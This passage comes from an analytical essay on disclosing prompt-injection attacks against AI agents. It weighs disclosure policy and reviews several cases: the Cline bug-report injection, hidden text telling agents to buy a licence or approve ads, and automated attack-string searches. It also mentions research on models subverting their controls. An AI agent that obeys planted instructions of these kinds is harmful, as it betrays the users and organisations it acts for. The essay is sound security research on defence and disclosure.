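OpenAI followed with a more limited program. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's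 internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to find out if OpenAI refuses it something important.

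METR's two reports on Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce's planned work at OpenAI, cover risks other than prompt injection. But the same kind of access would also remove much of a vendor team's advantage in studying injections. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss many risks, because those risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For prompt injection, those controls include the filters and permissions that the Arena left out.

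An embedded evaluator could, for instance, run OpenAI's trained attacker on Atlas before and after a security update and publish the two success rates. OpenAI's account omits these figures, which would show customers whether its fixes were keeping up with attacks. Publishing them would not require printing any attack strings.

### Testers without an invitation

Most people who demonstrated attacks on products had no such agreement with the vendor. A vendor's terms of use may forbid attacks even on the tester's own account, and a vendor that objects can close the account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind companies.

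*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, along with rules of conduct for testers. The second is for vendors to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to offer a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. The third is a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Such a system would suit prompt injection well, because an attack on one company's model may also work on another's.

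Vendors already accept reports of prompt injection, and some act on them quickly. Deciding what counts as a flaw is harder. Anthropic told Rehberger, for example, that its product was working as designed. A researcher who gets that answer can drop the matter or publish, and publishing without a safe harbor may carry a legal risk.

The attack on the coding tool Cline showed that a slow response can be worse than a refusal. A shared reporting system might have brought the problem to someone who could press Cline's makers to fix it, or at least warn the tool's users.

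## What attackers gain from a published attack

Publishing an attack adds danger only if it reaches people who can use it and would not otherwise have had it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework on this point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, while AI researchers were arguing about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse.

### Who learns something they can use

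Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for cases where an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, for example by discovering it independently or getting it from other attackers. Other attackers benefit only if they can understand and apply the research. Some criminals never read papers, and others lack the skill or equipment to act on them. A publication also helps attackers more if it contains everything needed for the attack than if it gives only the basic idea.

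The attackers who gain most from a published attack are skilled enough to use it but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want to hijack an email assistant. Forty would find a way by themselves, another 60 could follow a written description, and the other 900 could only run a finished program. Publishing the description adds 60 attackers, while publishing the program adds 960.

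Sharing among attackers can raise or lower these numbers. If one of the 40 already sells a program on a criminal forum, many of the others have it and attackers gain less from the publication. But one of the 60 could turn the published description into a program and sell it to the 900.

Research on defenses can help attackers too, as MELON's paper and code did when Nasr and colleagues gave them to their attacking model.

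Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, had earlier asked why programmers tend to favor openness and soldiers secrecy. He sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily probe a defense and learn from each failure, as they can with mass-market software. Much of prompt injection fits the second case, because attackers can practice on their own accounts. Outsiders have a harder time practicing on an agent that a company built for its own staff, so an article explaining how to attack it would help them more.

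Swire also compared attackers to investors, who quickly use any information that might make them money. The security writer Adam Shostack responded that an attacker, unlike an investor, needs only good enough information and can try things until something works. Swire replied that, if so, there was less reason to withhold information. The point applies strongly to attack strings, because an attacker needs only a string that works, not the one a researcher found, and participants in the Gray Swan competition found thousands that work.

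### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should stop arguing that publishing an attack does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, attackers get the knowledge even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They would also exclude the similar argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print, but they would still consider whether attackers would discover the attack themselves.

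This is good advice for a field that can agree on a policy, but almost anyone can find and publish a prompt injection attack. Preamble's silence in 2022 didn't stop Goodside from posting an example. An agreement among universities and large AI companies wouldn't bind hobbyists or security firms looking for publicity.

The rule also seems too strict about attacks that are already public. A researcher can't take those back, so withholding a near copy protects almost nobody. A researcher's prediction that an attack will soon become public deserves more suspicion, because the researcher usually wants to publish. A reasonable compromise would be to count what is already public and ignore predictions, unless the researcher knows of a particular paper that is about to appear.

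### Strings, methods and tools

The framework gives different answers for an attack string, a method described in prose and a ready-made tool.

| What is published | Would attackers have had it anyway? | Who could use it? | What would they still need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack string | Perhaps not that text, but often one that works as well | Anyone who can copy and edit text | A vulnerable target and a way to reach it |
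| Method in prose | Skilled attackers often would | People who can write and test attacks | Working texts, and a way to reach the target |
| Ready-made tool | Only if criminals already share or sell one | Almost anyone | Usually access to a model, and a way to reach the target |

An attack string takes little skill to use but can go out of date quickly, as most of the attacks on Gemini 2.0 did when Google trained its successor. The string remains useful against agents whose owners never update the model. The attacker may also have to change the string's goal, since researchers often choose a harmless one, such as opening a calculator.

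A published attack method stays useful for longer than the specific attack texts it produces. The search that Nasr and colleagues used beat most of the twelve defenses it was tested on, and it would probably work on defenses nobody has built yet. But the search follows a familiar procedure of proposing texts, scoring them and keeping the best, so a skilled attacker might well have thought of it without the paper.

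A ready-made tool gives the most help to people who couldn't have carried out the attack by themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the security term for novices who run other people's programs. They also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Government hackers may not need the tool, but a much larger number of criminals do.

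### When a model writes the attack

AI systems that write attacks make it easier to discover attacks independently. Someone with a cheap automated attacker, like those in Google's tests and AutoDojo, has little use for a published attack string. Stronger models also write better attacks, so more people will be able to find working ones as models improve.

The same AI systems also reduce the skill needed to use a published attack. A coding agent can turn a written description into a working program, so many of the 900 people who previously could only run a finished tool could now use the description. Publishing a method without its code therefore protects less than it did in 2020.

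It is hard to say which effect is larger. The MELON result is one of the few measurements of how much a paper helps an attacker who already has an automated search. The paper and code helped, but the attacker usually succeeded without them. Against the filter PIGuard, AutoDojo's attacker did slightly worse with extra information. Both experiments tested information about a defense, so they are only indirect evidence about published attacks. They suggest that a publication often gives some help to a well-equipped attacker who could already attack without it.

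Most criminals may not be that well equipped. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that they use AI mainly to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages, and have been slower than expected to adopt autonomous hacking. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an increase since January 2026 in forum posts offering to hire or partner with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. AI skills are apparently still scarce among criminals, but those who lack them can pay a specialist.

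The cost of running models may not hold attackers back for long either. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen access to AI models. Attackers could just as easily use stolen access to write injections.

### What attackers have put on the web

Several groups have looked for injections that real attackers planted. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. Two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

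Few of the injections in the archive were serious attacks. Site operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites, and common aims included keeping AI systems from using a page's content and detecting bots. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models that read the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance was about 1% or less when models received the page with its structure intact.

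Google published a similar study in April 2026. It searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each for well-known injection phrases. Gemini judged the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. But Google gave no totals, so if the starting number was small, the increase could amount to only a few attacks.

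In the study, Google didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft texts that researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be playing pranks or experimenting.

This is the best evidence that publication has done little harm so far, though the search would have missed some of the attacks that matter most. The EchoLeak email, for example, looked ordinary enough to get past Microsoft's injection classifier, so a copy might not contain any of the stock phrases. The copy would also have arrived by email, which Common Crawl doesn't collect.

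In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described more determined attackers and identified 22 techniques in its own monitoring data. In the most elaborate case, a page advertising supposedly military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attacker hid them in places such as invisible text, off-screen text and encoded data, and labelled the layers in the page's code. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad reviewer.

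Researchers had already described many of these hiding places, so the attacker may have been working from a published list. But spammers have hidden text from readers for decades, and a chatbot could have suggested the same tricks. A shared technique isn't enough to trace an attack to a paper.

Unit 42's figures may also overstate how dangerous the attacks were. Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the cases as attempts to destroy data, which it rates as critical, but its ratings reflect the attacker's apparent intent, not the chance of success. Google found a similar command to delete a user's files and thought it unlikely to work.

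Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, tested whether two real campaigns could succeed. One used a website with fake documentation for a Python package, where hidden text told agents that they had to buy a $3 license to fix an error. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models. Four paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other campaign, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two of the 26 models wrongly judged it legitimate, each under different conditions.

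The tests show that some agents would have fallen for the scam, but nobody has shown that any did. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for. Zscaler linked the same attacker to ten code repositories that point to similar sites. One of those sites, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, is also among Unit 42's examples, so adding up companies' reports would count some attackers twice.

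### What web scans cannot see

A web archive can contain attempted injections, but it can't show whether an agent read the page or followed the instructions. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. It doesn't include emails, calendar invitations, private documents or workplace chats either, although attacks on office assistants would mostly arrive through those channels. A site could also hide an injection from crawlers by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents.

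Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases from research papers, blogs and public demonstrations, along with variations of them, so they were bound to find attacks that resemble published ones. The large share of familiar templates therefore doesn't show that most attackers copy researchers, because the search would have missed attackers who invented their own wording.

Criminal forums show attacks before they reach victims. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, the July 2026 report behind much of the press coverage in August, describes tools on sale from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. One tool writes the instructions in white text on a white background, a technique researchers had predicted criminals would try. A PDF generator puts them in a part of the file that an agent might never read.

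Proofpoint considers the tools experimental, and *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted in November that widespread use had not been established. A $150 subscription still matters under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework because novices can now buy something close to a ready-made tool. An equivalent free tool from a researcher would therefore add less danger than before, though still some, because people who wouldn't pay a criminal could download it.

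### One attack that does trace back to a researcher

The clearest case of an attacker using a researcher's work is the attack on the coding tool Cline. Bargury (2026) reconstructed it from public records in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Cline's makers used an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports, and text in a report's title could make that agent install software. Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and got no response.

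Khan had made a copy of Cline's code repository to test the attack safely, and he left the copy public. From 2 January, anyone could read his test injections there. On 28 January, an unknown person submitted a bug report to the real repository containing an injection copied from Khan's tests, then stole the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline.

Khan published his findings in *Clinejection* on 9 February. He reported signs that someone had already tried the attack, but he couldn't tell whether it was a criminal or another researcher. Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after publication. But one of the stolen credentials still worked, and on 17 February the attacker used it to release an altered version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and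 found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

Khan's article came out 12 days after the original break-in, so it can't have been the cause. The attacker probably worked from his public test repository instead. Bargury infers this from the copied text and the timing, and thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The day before the break-in, the same person had attacked another company's repository with a different technique. Someone with those skills might have found Cline's flaw without help, but copying a tested injection was much easier, which puts the attacker close to the Goldilocks zone.

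The case did little harm, but it shows that reporting an attack privately doesn't keep it secret if the test files are public. The attack string can leak while its finder is still waiting for the vendor to respond.

### How quickly attackers use software exploits

Attackers of ordinary software have often moved faster. In December 2025, they used public exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web programming framework, against more than 50 organizations within hours. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 gives this example in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He still supports publishing such code because skilled attackers can write their own, but he accepts that it makes attacks more likely because novices run public code they don't understand.

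*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study, compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the target population and were more likely to start soon after the report. The study compares ways of disclosing a flaw, so it doesn't isolate the effect of exploit code, but it counts strongly against the idea that attackers would have found everything anyway. There seems to be no comparable study of prompt injection. It would need records of attacks from before and after each publication, and mostly only vendors could have those.

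Software exploits are easier to reuse than injections. A good exploit works nearly every time against every unpatched copy of a program, and attackers can scan the internet for those copies. An injection may work once in twenty tries, and only if an agent reads it. The vendor may also change the model overnight for all its customers. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have had little reason to adopt a new kind of attack while tricking people still works so well.

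The differences between prompt injections and software exploits could shrink. Agents are becoming more capable and more common, which makes them better targets, and many people run open models that nobody updates for them. Some injections already resemble software exploits. For example, Cline's agent ran the same way for every bug report, anyone on the internet could submit one, and text that had worked on Khan's copy of the repository also worked on the real one.

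## What defenders gain from a published attack

Security researchers usually justify publishing a software attack by pointing to the patch. A researcher reports a flaw, the vendor fixes it, and then the details come out. The flaw gets a number in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so anyone who runs the program can check whether their version is fixed. Attackers can read the details too, but the attack fails against everyone who has updated. The prospect of publication also gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry.

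IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes a culture in which people shared what they found through mailing lists such as Bugtraq and toolkits such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, and "defenders eventually caught up". But in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on an open-source security mailing list, a participant who posts as ROI AI called public vulnerability reports careless because they give attackers a roadmap. That dispute is about how much detail to publish, and it concerns software, where a patch normally does remove the flaw.

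### An attack with no patch

Disesdi Cox, an AI security researcher, thinks this reasoning fails for prompt injection. In November 2025 she published *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, which argues that testers should keep their attack strings private. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary.) Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes much of it in order to disagree. Her argument goes roughly like this:

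1. Publishing an attack makes people safer only if someone then removes the weakness it uses.
2. Prompt injection works because models can't reliably tell instructions from data. A vendor that blocks one attack string leaves that weakness in place.
3. Countless other wordings would exploit the same weakness, and an attacker who has one working string can find more by changing it.
4. Publishing a string therefore gives attackers a lasting advantage and defenders almost nothing.

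Experiments support the claim that other wordings will work. Willison notes that Aim got its EchoLeak email past Microsoft's injection classifiers through its wording alone. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses and, by searching, found texts that beat most of them.

Cox also relies on a mathematical proof, which is less convincing. Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any set of guardrails, and Cox (2026), in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, treats this as conclusive. But the proof starts from a prompt that the guardrails already block. It shows that a checker can't always prove that no program below a certain length could print that prompt, which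 doesn't determine whether the prompt is harmful. The conclusion also doesn't hold for a filter that rejects every prompt, which would let no attack through but would make the system unusable.

Vassilev's practical advice also counts against Cox's conclusion. He recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and adding them to the rules, because prompts that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

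The claim that attackers can easily vary a known string has mixed support. Cox says that a slight change to a published prompt will virtually always produce a new attack. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025), the formal paper behind this claim, draws mainly on research into image classifiers, where successful attacks lie in large connected regions and often transfer from one model to another. Small changes are more likely to weaken a text attack. Changing only the model's name in AgentDojo's standard attack halved its success rate against GPT-4o.

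Still, a working string can be a valuable starting point for an automated search. *Learning to Inject* explains that an injection has to make the agent call a specific tool with the right values, and random text almost never does. A search that starts from nothing therefore gets no signal about how to improve, a problem that starting from a working string avoids.

### Hide it or show it?

Miessler argues that an incomplete defense can still be worth having. He thinks studying real attacks helps defenders build protections, and that reducing the risk by 50% to 90% would be a significant gain. He gives no source for those figures, and the two ends of his range offer very different protection against an attacker who can try again. If an injection works 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent tries is 93%. Halving the success rate of each try lowers that chance only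 to 72%, while cutting the rate by 90% lowers it to 22%.

Developers use known attack strings to train some defenses. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. One of these, PIGuard, roughly halved the success of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, though it also made the agent much less useful. Cox's claim that disclosing successful prompts does nothing for anyone's safety is therefore too strong.

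Miessler also says that capable attackers have long known how to build programs that combine and vary attack strings, and that he could now get an AI model to build one from a single prompt. This is probably true of the people he has in mind, but it applies less to novices, whom a publication may help most, as Shevlane and Dafoe warned. Cox charges that testers endanger their clients by posting prompt libraries. Miessler replies that the testers he knows never publish a string that worked against a customer.

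The two also disagree about which software precedent applies. Miessler reads Cox as treating attack strings like zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. Researchers generally agree not to publish those immediately. Miessler instead compares the strings to Metasploit, a public exploit toolkit whose critics also said it would only help attackers. As evidence that such tools help defenders more, he cites research by his own AI system, though he admits the results were mixed. Neither comparison fits well. Researchers keep a zero-day secret until the patch arrives, so applying that rule to a weakness that never gets a patch would mean keeping it secret forever.

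Cox doesn't oppose all publication. In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026), she describes a procedure for building attacks on substitute models and measuring how well they transfer to others, and she says that attackers can use it. She says she published it because the heads of AI security companies had ignored her private warnings for more than a year. This is a traditional argument for disclosure, and it is compatible with keeping attack strings private. But a good attack method can keep producing new strings after the old ones stop working.

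Seven months before Cox, Michael Bargury (2025) started from the same premise, that vendors can't fix prompt injection, and reached the opposite conclusion in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Bargury, who later reconstructed the attack on Cline, says another working prompt often turns up on the day a vendor blocks the last one. He therefore objects to private reporting, because users will think the danger has passed if a vendor quietly collects successful injections and announces that it has fixed each one. He considers the risk part of the product, since an attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. People can't decide whether to accept that risk unless someone shows them what can go wrong.

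Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Nobody reports a new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and researchers instead share it publicly, he says, "or rather its hash", a short fingerprint of the file. This weakens the comparison, because defenders can use a hash to recognize a file without anyone receiving a copy. An attack string has no equally safe substitute, since its hash would match only the exact wording.

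Bargury and Cox disagree less than it first appears. Bargury wants disclosures to be about an agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt, and a researcher can show what an agent did while withholding the text that caused it. But without that text, outsiders can't check the result, and a vendor can dispute it.

Nasr and colleagues also worry about false confidence, but more in defenses than in fixes. They argue in their ethics statement that without strong public tests, people will build and deploy defenses that only look robust, and that this is a greater danger than misuse of the attacks. For example, a firm that saw only Meta SecAlign's low attack success rate on AgentDojo might have let an agent handle payments, then reconsidered after learning that the researchers' search almost always beat the defense. This argument justifies publishing the success rates and the method. It is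 a weaker reason to print working attack strings, because the firm could have reconsidered without reading one.

### Who needs the exact text

Defenders can use a published attack in at least five ways, and few of them require the public to have the attack string.

| Benefit | Who acts | What they need | Is the exact string necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a route in a product | The vendor | Steps that reproduce the attack | Usually, but a private report can supply it |
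| Training a model | Model developers | Many attacks that use different techniques | Yes, or a method that produces strings |
| Rejecting a weak defense | Researchers, and firms choosing a defense | An attack method, or a result they trust | No |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Firms that run agents | What access the attack used | No |
| Informing buyers | Customers | What the product did, and under what conditions | No, if they trust the tester |

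Defenders can still close an attack route much as they would in ordinary software. A September 2025 article listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page makes this point in its title, "Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". Microsoft could repair the link filter and browser rules that EchoLeak got past, even though it couldn't fix the model itself. Other vendors could use the finding alone to check whether their own lists of approved sites had the same gap.

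A firm without its own security researchers can gain most from a published attack by using it to tighten its agents' permissions. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) argues that much of the real risk comes from familiar security failures in systems that now have wider access. Old rules, such as denying access by default, therefore matter more than before. After reading that a bug report made Cline's agent install software, a firm can stop its own agent from installing anything. It doesn't need the bug report's wording to do this, and the restriction also works against wordings nobody has thought of yet.

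Buyers of ordinary software can look at a vendor's public record. An organizer of AI red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON argues in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that companies prove their software reliable through CVEs and disclosure programs. A list of injections can't provide that proof if each entry is just another wording of the same attack. Buyers would learn more from reports of what an agent did and whether the vendor then changed its design.

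With a published list of exact attack strings, a small firm can test its own agent in an afternoon without knowing how to write an attack. A description of the attacks wouldn't allow this. If any string works, the agent is certainly vulnerable, but if none works, the firm has learned much less, because the model's developer may have trained on the list.

### More attacks, weaker defense

Of the benefits to defenders, training depends most on having attack strings, so it offers the best case for publishing them in bulk. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a more resistant agent.

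They used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, introduced RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. PISmith works on the same principle. The experiment had three stages:

1. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 560 test cases of AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful strings. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.
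2. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
3. They tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that it had not met in training. One was static, and two were adaptive searches, including the evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues. The worst-case rate is the success rate of whichever attack did best.

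The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection had a worst-case rate of 47.5% (19 hijacked cases), compared with 27.5% (11 cases) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think the tools had become repetitive. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns the same reward for repeating it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy its variety features by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

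To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack. They condensed the descriptions into a short list and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. The researchers then built their own tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet on the list, and its score reached about 0.6.

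The table gives the worst-case rates for all three collections. The researchers also tried retraining by imitation, in which the model learns to copy the actions it takes when no attack is present.

| Model | Attack tool | Strings collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
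| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. The other three, including the one that favors PISmith, are one or two cases out of 40. The retraining method mattered even more than the collection. With PISmith's strings, switching from reinforcement learning to imitation lowered the worst-case rate from 47.5% to 12.5%, although the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

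The results show that the number of strings is a poor guide to their value, but not that extra strings do harm, since PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best protection. Differences in variety could plausibly explain why the number is a poor guide, but the tools also differed in how they sampled cases, and nobody has checked the technique scores against human judgment.

The 40 cases were also unusually hard. The researchers chose ones where static attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would work. Each of the three attacks still failed in more than half of these cases, so even PISmith's collection probably gave the model some protection.

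The result suggests that publishing one new technique helps a model developer more than publishing another thousand versions of an old one. A developer who understands the technique can generate the versions privately, but a novice attacker could use any of the published ones. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) also suggests that when a vendor advertises tests against thousands of successful attacks, buyers ask how many were really the same attack.

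Publishing attack strings might even make models more vulnerable to them. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, found that widely circulated test prompts can enter a model's training data and make the model fail more often on those particular prompts. They tested harmful requests from users, and it isn't clear whether injections have the same effect.

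### What changed after publication

Publication clearly got one product fixed, because Cline's makers acted on Khan's findings only after his article appeared. More often, a private report was enough, as when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the details became public.

The effect on model training is harder to trace. In an October 2024 statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had built its own sets of injections and trained the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them. Testers at a British and an American institute later developed attacks against that model that could evidently have taught Anthropic something, but the institutes kept them private. No vendor seems to have named a published attack string as its reason for retraining a model.

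Vendors' own teams have used published methods, though. TAP, the search method that did best in Google's tests of Gemini, came from a jailbreaking paper that other researchers presented at a 2024 conference. Google used TAP to check how much Gemini's training had helped.

Published attacks have most clearly changed how researchers test defenses. He et al. ran a public version of the search from Nasr et al. against two trained defenses for Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model. One was their own defense, PIPETTE, and the other was SecOPD. Static attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time on average against each, so those results would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. On the 40 hard cases, the search succeeded 30% of the time against SecOPD and 5% against PIPETTE.

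He and colleagues tested their own defense, PIPETTE, against attacks written by a small model that had no instructions to target PIPETTE's design. A stronger attacker might narrow the gap or reverse it. Because the search is public, others can test this once the team releases PIPETTE's code.

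## What to release, to whom and when

A researcher who finds an attack can do more than publish everything or nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe list things that AI researchers can publish separately, from basic insights and detailed results to code, datasets and easy-to-use tools. Researchers can also choose who gets each part, and when. A prompt injection has five such parts:

- the finding, meaning what the agent did and what access it used
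- the method for producing attack strings
- the test environment
- the attack strings themselves
- a tool that runs the attack

Graded release means publishing some of these openly and giving others only to chosen recipients, or later.

### The break-even point

Suppose that *A* attackers already have an attack, that publishing it would give it to *B* more, and that each attacker does one unit of harm. Publication also prompts defenders to act, which cuts the attack's success by a fraction *r*. Total harm then changes from *A* to (*A* + *B*)(1 − *r*), so publication reduces harm only if

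*r* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 attackers have the attack and publication gives it to 40 more. Defenders must then cut its success rate by more than 80% for there to be fewer successful attacks than before. If 40 attackers already have it and publication adds 10, a cut of more than 20% is enough.

Suppose one attack uses a flaw in a product, such as a gap in a link filter, and another uses a general wording that works on many models. The vendor can repair the flaw on its own servers, which cuts the first attack's success by 95%. Developers train on the general wording and update their filters, but attackers can reword it, so the second attack's success falls by only 30%.

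| Attackers before and after publication | Cut needed | Harm without publication | Harm after publishing the product flaw | Harm after publishing the general wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 50 | 80% | 10 | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40, then 50 | 20% | 40 | 2.5 | 35 |

Publishing the product flaw reduces harm in both cases. Publishing the general wording more than triples the harm if few attackers have the wording, but reduces the harm by an eighth if most of them do.

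The two rows could also describe the same attack at different dates, because attacks spread even without researchers' help. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which players wrote a prompt to protect a simulated bank account and tried to break into other players' accounts. Players could see the attacks on their own accounts and reused the best ideas. Over nine weeks, the most popular attack changed from a plain request to a role-play trick, and then to a rare token that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another writer had already published a list of such tokens, so publication also helped that attack spread. Real attacks probably spread more slowly, since most victims of an injection never see it and few of them are attackers. But as an attack spreads, a smaller cut would justify publishing it.

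### Unequal attackers, slow fixes and private warnings

The formula treats all attackers as equally harmful. Suppose the 40 newcomers are novices who each do a quarter as much harm as one of the original 10. Together they do as much harm as the original 10, so the required cut falls from 80% to 50%.

The defense may stop novices more often than skilled attackers, though. A filter trained on the published string might stop 90% of the novices' attempts, because they copy it word for word, but only 10% of the skilled attackers' attempts, because they rewrite it. The skilled attackers would then do 9 units of harm and the novices 1, so publication would shift some of the harm to novices but leave the total at 10.

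Fixes also take time. Suppose each attacker does one unit of harm a week. Without publication, the original 10 attackers do 520 units in a year. If the researcher publishes the product flaw immediately, 50 attackers do 50 units a week until the fix arrives, and 2.5 units a week are done after that. Immediate publication therefore reduces the year's harm only if the vendor fixes the flaw in less than about eight weeks.

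A researcher can usually warn the vendor privately before publishing. If the vendor then takes eight weeks to fix the flaw and the researcher publishes on the day of the fix, the year's total is 190 units. If the researcher publishes immediately and the fix still takes eight weeks, the total is 510 units.

Publication should therefore be compared with a private warning as well as with silence. If a warning alone would cut the attack's success by a fraction *s*, publication does better only if

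*r* > 1 − (1 − *s*) × *A* / (*A* + *B*).

With 10 attackers, 40 newcomers and a warning that halves the attack's success, the required cut rises from 80% to 90%. If the vendor ignores the warning, *s* is zero and the required cut falls back to 80%. Cline's makers, for example, did not respond to Khan's private report but fixed the flaw about half an hour after he published.

Publication does harm even after the fix is complete. In the example, it raises weekly harm from 0.5 units to 2.5, because 40 more people can attack whatever the fix missed. Publication is worthwhile only if it helps someone else, such as another vendor with the same gap in its filter.

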